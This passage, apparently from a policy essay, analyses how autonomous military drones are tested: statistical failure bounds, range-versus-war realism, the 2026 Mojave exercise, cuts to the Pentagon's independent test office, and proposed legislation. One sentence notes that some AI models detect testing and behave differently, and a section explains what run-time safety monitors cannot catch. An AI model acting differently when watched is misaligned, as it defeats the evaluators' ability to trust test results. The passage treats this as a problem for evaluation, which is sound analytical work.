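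An army studying enemy drones faces a similar choice. It can usually test its jammers and interceptors against an unarmed drone that flies like the enemy's, just as Bacchus used harmless bacteria. If it wants to know whether an enemy's software would recognise its vehicles in camouflage, it may have to train similar software itself, which is closer to Jefferson.

Some of the remedies from biology also work less well for software. A laboratory can keep a dangerous strain in one freezer and later destroy it in front of witnesses, but no inspector can be sure of finding every copy of a trained model. The contractor that copied the bomblet also had no American germ-weapon programme to pass its findings to, because the United States had given up biological weapons in 1969. But an army that trains a model to imitate an enemy's drone probably has drones of its own that could run the model.

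## What a controlled test can show about behaviour in war

Evaluators can run even a well-chosen test only a limited number of times, and only where they have permission to fly. A drone that attacks no ambulance in 60 dusk flights, the pass mark suggested earlier, could still attack about one in every 20 ambulances it meets at dusk. More flights without an attack would lower that figure, but more flights of the same kind would not help evaluators judge whether the test resembles a war.

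### How many clean flights are enough

Suppose that each flight has the same chance, p, of ending in an attack on an ambulance, and that flights are independent. The chance of n clean flights in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean flights, evaluators conventionally calculate a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the value of p that would give such a streak only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of roughly 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is 4.9% for 60 flights and 3.7% for the 80 runs in which a drone never attacked a tractor while the sun was high. To bring it below 1%, the drone has to fly 299 times without a mistake.

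The 95% means that if many drones with a failure rate of 1% or more took this test, at most 5% of them would pass. It is not the chance that a drone that passes has a failure rate below 1%. That chance also depends on how many of the drones tested were bad, as it did with the useless drugs.

Requiring 299 flights without a failure also rejects some good weapons. A drone that attacks an ambulance once in 1,000 flights has about one chance in four of doing so during the test. Evaluators can instead allow one failure in 473 flights, which gives the same 1% bound on the failure rate, and the same drone will then pass 92% of the time. But they have to choose between the two tests before they start. If they plan 299 flights, see one failure and only then extend the series to 473, a drone with a failure rate of 1% will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

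### Terrain, weather and jamming

The bound applies only to the conditions the drone flew in, and only if they occur in the same proportions as in the test. Suppose an army expects to use its drone over four kinds of terrain, in five kinds of weather and at three levels of jamming, and wants a bound below 1% for every combination. The table assumes that a range crew can run 20 flights a day, every day of the year, and that the drone never makes a mistake.

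| What the army wants to cover | Combinations | Clean flights needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One terrain, one kind of weather, no jamming | 1 | 299 | 15 days |
| Four terrains, five kinds of weather | 20 | 5,980 | 10 months |
| The same at three levels of jamming | 60 | 17,940 | 2.5 years |
| The same by day, at dusk and at night | 180 | 53,820 | 7.4 years |

Real conditions are much more numerous than test conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) lists factors from sun angle to wildlife and puts the possible combinations at "billions to trillions".

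No army will fly for seven years, so a more likely plan is 300 flights, five in each of the 60 combinations. If the drone makes no mistakes on any of them, the bound on its average failure rate is still 1%. But suppose the drone makes mistakes only over a foggy town under heavy jamming, where it attacks an ambulance on 30% of flights. It has a 17% chance of completing its five flights there without a mistake. Its average failure rate over the 60 combinations is only 0.5%, so the bound is correct, but an army that fights a winter campaign in a foggy city against an enemy with good jammers will see a failure rate close to 30%.

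Engineers can reduce the number of test flights. They can choose 20 of the 60 combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as fog with heavy jamming, occurs at least once. This can expose faults that need two conditions together, but it may miss a fault that appears only when fog, a town and heavy jamming are combined. Or they can run all the combinations in simulation, use a program to search for conditions where performance changes quickly, and fly the real drone mainly in those conditions. The Department of Defense recommends such searches if the simulation is representative enough.

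For older equipment, engineers can also use a physical model to predict performance between tested conditions. If a shell flies as predicted at 0°C and at 30°C, they don't need to fire 299 shells at 15°C. There may be no such model for learned software, and a small change in the input image can change its output a great deal.

### Swarms and software updates

The formula also holds only if the flights are independent. Ten drones that fly together 30 times make 300 flights, but drones with the same software tend to fail together. If all ten always succeed or fail together, the 300 flights count as only 30, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. If the outcomes within a swarm have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction from survey statistics divides 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, which leaves about 55 independent flights and a bound slightly above 5%. Errors can also spread within a swarm. One drone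 may mark an ambulance as a target and send the position to the other nine. Testing drones singly would not reveal this, however many flights were made.

A software update causes a different problem, because p is the failure rate of one version. If engineers retrain the recognition software after the 299 clean flights, those flights tested a version that the drone no longer runs. How much of the evidence still applies depends on the change. A new radio driver probably does not affect target recognition, but retraining can change how the software classifies scenes that the engineers never meant to affect. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), the rapid pace of such changes is one reason why test teams struggle to generalise from particular tests.

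Evaluators can replay every recorded scene through both versions of the system and make new flights wherever their outputs differ. This costs much less than repeating the whole test, but it cannot reveal new faults in kinds of scenes that nobody recorded.

### Judging that a test resembles a war

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined whether missile tests could predict performance in war in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. American crews test-fired intercontinental missiles west from California to a lagoon in the Marshall Islands. In a war, the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic to the Soviet Union. Before each test, the Air Force also moved the missile from its silo to California and replaced the nuclear warhead with instruments. The missiles landed close to their targets, and planners used the measured errors to estimate how many Soviet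 silos an attack would destroy.

Critics replied that small variations in gravity along the Arctic route could push every missile off course in the same direction, and that flights across the Pacific would never show it. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger acknowledged to senators that nobody could know how accurate the missiles would be in a real war. Defenders thought satellites had mapped the earth's gravity well enough to rule out a large error. More flights to the Marshall Islands could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether those flights were relevant. The Air Force proposed firing unarmed missiles from working silos in Montana, but Congress would not pay for launches over inhabited states.

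MacKenzie concluded that an inference from test to use always depends on a judgement that the two are alike in the ways that matter. Someone with a reason to dispute that judgement can always find some difference. Those who doubted the missiles included supporters of bombers, who wanted the money for aircraft, and opponents of first-strike plans.

Testing can still be useful even though its conditions differ from those of war. Someone who points to a difference should be able to explain how it would change the result. Physics helped identify which differences mattered for the missiles, since gravity affects a missile's path and the colour of its paint does not. For learned software, it is much harder to say which differences are harmless. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical vehicle that seems to obey stop signs but has learned to stop for a certain shade of red. Similarly,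 if every ambulance on a test range is the same white van, a drone may learn to spare only that van and still complete all 299 flights without an error.

### What changes when there is an enemy

In the foggy-town example, the average failure rate is 0.5% only if the 60 combinations are equally common. An enemy who discovers the weakness will try to make flights over foggy towns under heavy jamming more common. If one flight in five takes place in those conditions, the average rises to 6%, with no change to the drone. A failure rate measured on a range therefore depends partly on how the opponent behaved there.

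Even a known countermeasure can make a drone fail. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit spent four days in Alaska testing long-range attack drones meant to keep working through jamming and false navigation signals. According to UAS Vision's *Jammed and Confused*, the project's aim was to find such drones and buy them in large numbers. One drone repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and crashed into a hill, as C4ISRNET's *This week in photos* recounts, and another flew past its target and burned. These failures are good evidence against the drones, because an enemy could do at least as much as the range crew. A success would have been weaker evidence in their favour, because it would have covered only the jammers the crew had brought.

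Very rare failures are also impractical to measure because they require too many test flights. To show with 95% confidence that a drone attacks a crowded bus less than once in 100,000 flights, evaluators would need about 300,000 flights without such an attack, which would take 41 years at 20 a day. The Department of Defense accepts that many of the worst failures are this rare and that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, so it wants testing and monitoring to continue in the field.

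People also behave differently on a range. A rested operator with a safety officer beside him is more likely to catch a wrong target than one who has been awake for 30 hours under shellfire. But a range can also make the drone's task harder than it would be in war, because soldiers who face only blanks may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Some AI models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which is another reason to doubt that good conduct on a range will continue elsewhere.

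### What the Pentagon's methods add

The Department of Defense concluded in its February guidebook that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Several methods in the September guidebook are ways to manage without it. All of them can make a test more informative, but some also make deployment easier.

Run-time assurance adds a simple, predictable program, called a monitor, that can override the autonomous software. For the drone, the monitor might block any attack outside a box on the map and send the drone home if it loses its position. Evaluators can then try riskier manoeuvres, and part of the safety case rests on a program that engineers can check line by line. But the monitor can only enforce limits that a simple program can detect. It can detect that the drone has left the box, but not that a vehicle inside the box is an ambulance, because that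 is the problem the complicated software was there to solve. The Department of Defense also calls it a significant challenge to define the safety boundary and check it in real time. If the monitor steps in 40 times during 300 clean flights, evaluators should report both numbers.

In adversarial testing, people or programs playing the enemy look for inputs and tactics that make the weapon fail. For the foggy town, this would be far more efficient than flying every combination five times, since a good opponent would search for the combination in which the drone fails. If the opponent finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the drone may be robust or the opponent may have been unimaginative. The guidebook acknowledges that assumptions about the enemy may be wrong.

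Cognitive instrumentation means recording what the software perceived and how it reached its decision, as well as what it did. Such a recording can show that a drone spared an ambulance only because it mistook the vehicle for a shed. That flight would still count as clean, but the error is a warning that the drone may not recognise ambulances. The recordings can also help testers tell whether an error came from a faulty sensor or a lack of training data. They are less useful for neural networks, whose internal states may remain unintelligible, and the Department of Defense admits that resources for the method are lacking. The recordings would probably also cause more capability spillover than anything else the evaluators produce.

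Task-based certification resembles the way an army qualifies its pilots. The drone might earn a certificate for reconnaissance over farmland in daylight, and later another for attacking vehicles there, while evaluators withhold one for towns. Each approval then covers a task instead of the whole machine, which suits statistical testing. But soldiers find new uses for their equipment. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which aircrews learned to drop on moving vehicles. The Department of Defense also counts it as a benefit that certificates allow "incremental fielding of capabilities as the system matures". A sponsor who could not have got the whole weapon approved this year can therefore get a small part of its capabilities into service, and the unit using it will then ask for the rest.

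The same guidebook describes a cheaper method that involves no flying. Before an uncrewed aircraft's first flights under neural-network control, a team drew a diagram of who and what could give it commands, and worked out how each command could cause harm if it came late, early or not at all. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety checks, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the pilot and the software, and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Such an analysis gives no failure rate, and its quality depends on who takes part. But it can reveal a hazard before the team has any successful results to show a purchasing official.

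### Heat, batteries and autonomy in the Mojave

From 20 to 29 July 2026, the U.S. Army held its largest trial of new battlefield technology so far, *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert. *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (U.S. Army, 2026) had presented the trial as a milestone in modernisation. About 9,700 soldiers tried nearly 100 technologies and fought a simulated battle against an opposing force based at the fort.

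In October The Wall Street Journal reported that much of the equipment had performed poorly. According to a detailed retelling on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), the temperature came close to 43°C, servers overheated, and batteries ran down and would not recharge. Soldiers soaked T-shirts in iced water and laid them over failing antennas. A drone made by the American defence company Anduril should have kept circling, but the sun forced it down. Its operator, Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, said a gust could throw it into a hillside, and it lost its signal behind ridges. Another drone, from Theiss UAV Solutions, took ten minutes to get into the air after a long wait for its battery.

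Soldiers used very little autonomy, so this was not clearly a failure of autonomous weapons. According to 凤凰网, they flew the drones for at most half their maximum endurance, without full autonomy or any help from AI. A second retelling, Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, reports only that soldiers did not make full use of the autonomous functions and AI tools. This weaker version fits better with DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), whose reporter spent four days at the exercise. Some drones could track a target or fly home by themselves after losing contact, and one troop had software that let a single operator fly three at once. But soldiers identified the targets on a video feed and decided which to attack, and the military required a person to take part in every AI-enabled decision by Anduril's Bolt-M.

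None of the three accounts attributes a failure to autonomous software. Most of the problems came from heat, batteries, wind, terrain and crowded airspace. A swarm of five small drones, for example, turned back early because three helicopters carrying senior officers had entered the same airspace. The exercise hardly tested the drones' autonomy, so it can't prove that autonomous targeting fails or that better batteries would have made the drones ready.

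The causes of some drone problems remain uncertain. The Army kept the companies' staff out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage alone, as they would in a war. That made the trial more realistic, but it also made it harder to tell whether a problem came from a broken drone or a badly trained operator. One soldier reported a 30-second delay on Teledyne FLIR's Rogue 1 drone. A company spokesman called the report "suspect" and told DefenseScoop that the company had been given very little time to train the operators. Army evaluators could match soldiers' complaints with digital logs, but they concentrated on a new command network, not the drones.

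Anduril's reply to The Wall Street Journal illustrates MacKenzie's point. The company confirmed the overheating and said that the drone had earlier been tested in hot and cold conditions. Bennett told DefenseScoop that the drone got hotter the longer it stayed in the air searching, and a general who helped run the exercise described electronics sitting on scorching rock. The earlier tests may have reproduced the air temperature but not the hot rock or the long search, and somebody had judged them similar enough to conditions in the field.

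The exercise also produced good results. A platoon that was down to one armoured vehicle used drones to destroy passing enemy vehicles from cover. A hybrid-electric drone with water cooling worked day and night. A squadron commander reported that the new data-sharing tools had cut by two-thirds the time he needed to plan a mission and pass it on. But the exercise took place over ten days in July in one desert, so it covered only a few of the 60 combinations in the earlier example, however many flights the soldiers made.

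Senior leaders nevertheless called the event a success on the day it ended, and they announced the next step before the evaluators had anything to share. Defense Daily's *Army Readies To Scale NGC2, Details Successes, Challenges From Largest Experiment* reported that the Army was preparing to issue the command network more widely, while the evaluators told DefenseScoop in August that they were still working on the results. The network is not a weapon, and earlier trials in the series may have given leaders good reasons for confidence.

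### Does more realism bring deployment closer?

Testing in harsher and more lifelike conditions, the obvious lesson from the Mojave, can bring drones closer to deployment. A trial with finished drones, ordinary soldiers and a determined opponent already includes most of what a deployment requires. At Fort Irwin, a team of scouts set out for an observation post with 11 batteries and a carrying case for one drone, arrived exhausted, and learned to take two batteries and leave the case behind. That lesson will help a unit that takes the drone to war, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the drone is a danger to civilians. People who want to restrain these weapons can reasonably fear that asking for more realistic tests means training more units to use them.

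But evaluators rarely need every realistic element in the same trial. To learn whether heat disables the drone, they need the real drone and several hours of hot weather, but no warhead or infantry. To test whether it recognises ambulances, they can use an unarmed stand-in with the same camera. The Department of Defense describes a series of such stand-ins, from foam hobby planes to converted fighters, but adds that results from them may not apply to the final weapon. Evaluators can use a simulator to test whether a tired operator will overrule a bad choice by the drone.

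Separate trials will miss faults that appear only in combination, as the Anduril drone's overheating possibly did. The whole weapon must therefore be tested under hard conditions before anyone claims it is fit for war, though narrower claims require less testing. If nobody has yet proposed to field the weapon, evaluators can skip the full trial and report the gap, but this is useful only if officials then treat "untested" as a reason not to use the weapon. Those who want to field it will object that in a sudden war the army will use it anyway, and that soldiers and civilians will suffer because the trial was skipped. This objection is stronger if such a war is likely and if the army already has the weapon in its stores.

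### Wording a result so that it expires

Suppose the drone has made its 299 clean flights. "The drone passed its ambulance test" is true, and a sponsor could attach it to almost any request. Evaluators could instead write:

> Between 2 and 27 March 2026, Mark B drones running software version 4.2 made 299 flights near ambulances and attacked none. For flights like these, the attack rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. All flights were over open farmland in daylight, at 5 to 25°C, without jamming, with one drone at a time and operators who had three weeks' training. The safety monitor overrode the software in 11 flights, and the result holds only with the monitor switched on. Nobody has tested the drone at dusk, in towns, under jamming or in a swarm. The result expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the software, the camera or the monitor.

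The second sentence gives the failure rate before the confidence level because a hurried reader may take "95% confidence" to mean that the drone is 95% safe. The words "for flights like these" express a judgement that other flights are similar to the tested ones, and the next sentence gives an opponent enough detail to dispute it. An official at an airfield beside a town could cite "open farmland" as a reason to refuse the drone, rather than relying on general unease.

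Evaluators have to state the untested conditions in the same paragraph as the result. MacKenzie noticed that the people who built missile guidance systems were often less certain about them than officials who were committed to the missiles but had not done the measurements. He called this pattern the certainty trough. If it holds for drones, officials are unlikely to check an annex for reasons to doubt a test result. No list of untested conditions can be complete, so evaluators should name the ones soldiers are most likely to meet and state that the result applies only to the tested conditions.

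A test result needs an expiry date even though any change to the drone already cancels it, because the enemy's jammers change and equipment ages even when nobody touches it. The founder of Theiss told The Wall Street Journal that his company's drones at Fort Irwin were more than three years old and that their batteries may have deteriorated. A launch time measured when the drones were new could have been misleading by July 2026, though nobody had altered the design.

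Repeating the 299 flights each year takes 15 days on a range, which is manageable for one weapon but a serious burden for 50. Officials may start to extend expiry dates routinely. A base can keep using its only defence against drones after the test result expires, but whoever decides to do so can no longer cite the old test as current evidence and has to justify the decision on other grounds.

Evaluators can also ask engineers to build some of the limits into the weapon. The run-time monitor could prevent the drone from arming after sunset, outside the mapped farmland, or with any software other than version 4.2. A commander who needs the drone at night may get the limit removed, but he will have to ask, and the request will show that he knew he was going beyond the tested conditions.

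## Who runs the test and who may act on the result

An expiry date on a test result has little effect unless someone with no stake in the weapon can hold officials to it. In most armed forces, the people who run trials belong to the service that wants to buy the weapon, which also sets their budgets and decides their promotions. Since 1983 the United States has also had a test office outside the services. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its civilian staff by about three-quarters.

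### Why Congress created a separate test office

In Vietnam, American soldiers died because their M16 rifles jammed. The rifle had done well in early trials, but the Army later ordered cartridges with a different gunpowder, which fouled the mechanism. By the early 1980s, members of Congress were hearing complaints about newer weapons too, including the Sergeant York gun. The services ran their own operational tests, so officers often had to report bad results to someone who needed the weapon to pass.

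The Senate voted 91–5 in 1983 for an independent testing office, according to a letter to Hegseth that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August. Its director, the director of operational test and evaluation, reports directly to the secretary of defense and to Congress, so bad news doesn't have to pass through the service that wants the weapon. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The president can dismiss the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons.

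The first director, John Krings, didn't take office until 1985. He had been a test pilot at McDonnell Douglas, one of the largest arms makers. People who know how to test weapons have usually worked for someone who makes or buys them, so a separate office can't be entirely free of the industry's habits.

### What the office can delay

A large American weapons programme normally begins with low-rate initial production, a small first batch that provides weapons for testing and gets the factory running. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major programme can't go beyond this stage until it has completed its initial operational test, which can't be based only on simulation. Some of the director's powers are much stronger than others.

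| What the director does | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|
| Approves the test plan and its planned funding in writing | Operational testing cannot start without approval |
| Decides how many weapons the programme buys for testing | Binding |
| Reports on the test to the secretary and Congress | No final decision on full production until Congress has the report |
| Judges the weapon ineffective or unsuitable | Advice, which the secretary may reject |
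| Comments on developmental testing | Advice |

The director can therefore delay a weapon but cannot veto it. The law requires a report, but the report doesn't have to be favourable. The director must send Congress the same report that goes to the secretary, who can add comments but can't change it. If the secretary buys a weapon that the director considers ineffective, the committees that control the money will know the director's assessment.

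The department can also put a weapon into operational use before the final decision on production. The director must then report "as soon as practicable". This exception could matter a lot for autonomous drones, because an army could fight a whole campaign with the first batch.

The law bars the manufacturer's employees from helping to conduct the test unless the department plans for them to operate or maintain the weapon in combat. It also bars any company that helped develop the weapon from setting the criteria for judging it.

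The programme pays for the test from its own public funds, which it would otherwise spend on the weapon, so it has a reason to keep the test short. The main check on this is the director's power to reject a plan with too little funding.

These rules apply to major programmes, which the law defines mostly by cost, although the director can designate others. Cost is a poor guide to how dangerous an autonomous weapon is, since a cheap drone can mistake an ambulance for a target as easily as an expensive one.

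### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that the law did not require. Military Times (2026) reported that he cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. The number of posts later rose to 45. The breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June, adds up to only 89 posts before the cuts, presumably because it counts different things. The office is now at either 36% or 51% of its former size, depending on which starting figure is used.

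The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. The staff cuts don't account for the whole drop, since some programmes had finished testing and the department had cancelled or merged others. Even with the shorter list, there are now about 3.8 programmes per civilian post, up from 2.1 or 3.0, depending on the starting figure.

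The remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. According to Military Times, one of the gaps was in electronic warfare, which is the expertise needed to test how drones behave under jamming. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when a contractor stopped work. The office lost its senior civilian deputies, who ranked roughly level with a two-star general. A more junior official may find it harder to tell a general that a test plan is inadequate.

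Coverage is thinnest among programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that lets the services skip many of the usual purchasing steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programmes, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more of them. GAO reported that staff worried the services could use the fast track to avoid operational tests, but it did not say that any service had done so.

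A major programme needs the director's report, so if the office has too few testers, it will either delay the programme or write a less thorough report. A fast-track programme outside the office's oversight can go ahead without a report. The Pentagon therefore has some reason to keep enough testers for bombers and aircraft carriers, but much less reason to do so for drones it wants to buy quickly.

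This gap could soon involve far more money. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Senator Joni Ernst as saying that the budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems, rises from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to $55 billion in fiscal 2027.

### The case for speed

In November 2025 Hegseth summarised his approach to buying weapons: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A slow purchase can also lead to deaths, because soldiers have to fight without the weapon in the meantime. American purchases are slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, up from ten years for a similar group in 2019.

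Hegseth's order also projected savings of $300 million a year, and GAO agreed that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a weapon that had done so because of the cuts.

Michael Gilmore, who directed the test office from 2009 to 2017, answered such arguments in his annual reports. He argued that programmes ran late mostly because tests uncovered real faults, and seldom because of the testing itself. GAO takes much the same view and compares testing to a canary in a coal mine. The Pentagon also made this point when it read a draft of GAO's December report and complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays.

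If Gilmore is right, cutting testers mostly saves the time needed to find and repair faults. But his argument is weaker for a drone whose design may be out of date within a year. An army can't spend two years testing such a drone. It needs short tests instead, repeated whenever the software changes, and these would probably require more testers.

The August letter quotes a former Trump administration official who doubted that the office could carry out its legal duties with "a couple of handfuls of people". Congress asked the office to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing within 60 days of a 2026 spending law. According to Military Times, the office had not done so by May.

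### Ten AI projects

The Pentagon has a separate, much smaller group for what it calls responsible AI. GAO's survey of ten military AI projects, published in October 2026, also examined how well they followed the department's six responsible AI tenets. Most had taken at least initial steps. But four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, KJZZ reported. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding.

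Even if GAO had chosen the ten projects at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a share of anywhere from about 12% to 74% across all the department's AI projects. GAO's figures on the group itself do not depend on a sample. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that only three of the group's ten authorised posts were filled in February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council meant to share advice between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

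GAO argued for filling the posts partly because this would help the department adopt AI faster. Pentagon officials may find that persuasive, but it is also a reason to doubt that people who want testing to restrain military AI can rely on this group to do it.

### Who pays and promotes the testers

A tester whose next job depends on the programme manager has a reason to understate a fault. Giving testers their own budget and promotion board removes that pressure. GAO found that the services' testers still rely on programmes for funding, and some programmes have little to spare for test equipment such as simulators.

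However, a separate budget line is easy to find and cut, as Hegseth showed. Congress responded in the fiscal 2026 defence act by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth in August said he was not meeting this requirement. "Enough" is hard to enforce. A fixed levy on every weapons purchase might work better, because the test budget would grow as the military bought more weapons. A secretary could still leave posts empty, and testers who hope to work in industry later would still have a reason to soften their criticism.

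### Inside the team or outside it

GAO wants testers to join programmes early, when officials are planning the purchase and writing the contract. Officials at nearly half the programmes it examined had not asked testers for advice at that stage. Leaving testers out can cause delays, because the contract has to include the right to use a company's data and computer models. Air Force testers told GAO that getting them had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. For the drone, an early tester could insist on full sensor recordings and a large set of dusk scenes before the company had a reason to refuse.

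Early involvement removes the pressure to accept whatever data the company offers at the end, but it creates a new pressure to pass the drone. Suppose a tester suggests in March that engineers retrain the drone on side views of ambulances. In November the same tester has to judge whether the retraining worked, and has a personal interest in finding that it did. After months of shared meetings, the tester may also find it awkward to fail a colleague's drone.

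The army can get most of the benefit by assigning different people to the two jobs. Early testers would negotiate for data and help engineers find faults, and an outside evaluator would choose the final scenes and write the judgement. A sponsor could evade this by having the early testers draft the final plan for the evaluator to sign. An evaluator with four programmes to cover would be tempted to sign a competent draft.

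GAO made 13 recommendations to bring testers in early, test in repeated short cycles and ask users for feedback. The Pentagon accepted seven in full and five in part, and rejected one. According to the August letter, the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of them. GAO wants weapons that work to be delivered faster, so an evaluator who wants to avoid speeding up deployment should expect early involvement to help the sponsor as well.

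### A test that can block but not approve

The earlier advice sets a block-only rule, under which officials may refuse a weapon that has passed but may not approve one that has failed. Its effect on the sponsor's calculation depends on what happens after a pass and after a failure.

In the earlier example, a trial costs $10 million and an order is worth $1 billion. A useless weapon has a 5% chance of passing and a good one has an 80% chance. Suppose that any separate decision clears one in ten of the useless weapons that passed and nine in ten of the good ones. The table shows the maker's average profit.

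| Rule | Useless weapon | Good weapon |
|---|---|---|
| A pass wins the order | $40 million | $790 million |
| A pass wins the order, and officials also approve one in ten weapons that fail | $135 million | $810 million |
| A failure blocks the weapon, and a pass leads to a separate decision | –$5 million | $710 million |
| The same block-only rule, but the government pays for the trial | $5 million | $720 million |

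Letting officials overrule a few failures helps the maker of a useless weapon far more than the maker of a good one, because useless weapons fail much more often. The block-only rule, under which officials cannot overrule a failure, turns the $40 million gain for the maker of a useless weapon into a loss. But if the government pays for the trial, as it usually does for large weapons, that maker can still expect a small profit.

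The rule also reduces a good weapon's chance of approval from 80% to 72%, so some soldiers will go without a weapon that would have helped them.

The separate decision is useful only if officials base it on different evidence, such as a hazard analysis or a short trial by an opposing team. If they only reread the test report, they will approve everything that passed, and the block-only rule will have no effect. Sponsors can also evade a block by giving the weapon a new version number and retesting it until it passes by luck. A block should therefore apply to later versions until the engineers show what they changed and why it should matter.

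A sponsor can also avoid failing by never holding the test. The block-only rule needs a second rule for missing evidence.

### Missing evidence, old approvals and waivers

If officials refuse a weapon whenever required evidence is missing, the sponsor gains nothing by withholding that evidence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed a version of this problem in 1981. If an official assumes that a drone with no dusk result performed as badly as possible at dusk, a company whose drone did fairly well will want to reveal its result. Once the companies with better results have revealed them, the official can infer that the others are withholding poor ones.

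By contrast, the counter-drone memo of September 2026 puts pressure on an official who delays, even if the sponsor's data are incomplete. The memo's supporters would answer that a strict default can leave a base undefended because a busy tester hasn't reviewed a file. That is a real danger while the test office is short of staff. Opponents of a weapon could also block it indefinitely by keeping the office too small to test it.

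A sponsor can get around default refusal by supplying a little weak evidence. For example, three flights at dusk prove very little, but the dusk evidence is no longer missing. The rule should therefore specify how much evidence is required, such as 60 flights without an attack on an ambulance.

Approvals, like test results, can expire. When one does, the sponsor has to justify keeping a weapon that a unit already uses, so nobody has to campaign for its removal. Sponsors can evade the limit by seeking routine extensions or by describing a new weapon as a minor variant of an approved one.

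Every such system needs waivers for emergencies. Recording each waiver with a name and a reason lets people trace it later. Congress already requires some of this for autonomous weapons. The defence act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report every year through 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons that it has approved or deployed, including any for which it waived the senior review. The act for fiscal 2026 also requires it to notify the defence committees of waivers under Directive 3000.09.

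These reports go to the committees, so the public may never learn what is in them. The department can also avoid needing a waiver by classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous, or it can send a report late. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes one way to enforce deadlines. The Senate's draft defence act would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

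### The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act

Two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced a bill in 2026 that would put many of these ideas into law. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would require the under secretary for research and engineering to verify an autonomous weapon before prototyping or formal development, and again before fielding. The current directive requires no senior review at the prototype stage. An earlier check could stop a bad idea before much money is spent on it, but it could also burden a researcher who wants a prototype only to study how it fails.

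The bill would make the operational test director responsible for testing every covered weapon, regardless of purchasing route. This would formally close the fast-track gap, but with 45 civilian posts, the director could hardly examine another 95 fast-track efforts in any depth.

The bill's choice of verifier is a weakness. The directive currently requires three senior officials to agree. Under the bill, the under secretary would act alone at the first stage and would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the second. The current under secretary, Emil Michael, is responsible for developing new military technology, and the Pentagon's AI office now reports to him. He may be a careful reviewer, but the bill would let the official whose job is to promote these weapons also approve them.

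A verification would last three years, long enough for a drone with monthly software changes to go through about 36 versions. The bill calls for further testing when the software changes, but it would also treat a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified, without defining the phrase. On the other hand, it would require older weapons without a valid verification to go through the review as if they had never been deployed, including systems that earlier rules exempted.

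The secretary could exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors, but only after completing the review and finding the weapon safer and more reliable than verified alternatives with continuous supervision. The secretary would have to notify the four congressional defence committees, and the exemption would take effect if none of them objected within 30 days. Inaction would therefore count as approval, which reverses the usual default. Even an objection might not hold up in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't block an executive decision without passing a law.

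The bill also lets the under secretary waive an updated legal review for a weapon deployed in a real conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The secretary would report every year until 2037 on how the law is administered. But the bill does not list what the report must contain, so the Pentagon could comply without reporting how many waivers it granted.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Related provisions could survive in the annual defence act. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of that act includes a version of the senior review, as Liang reported. It also includes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly on human authority over lethal force, which O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The committee approved the draft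 18–9 in June, but according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, both houses still had to pass their own versions and then agree on a common text. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include such limits.

### The British safety case

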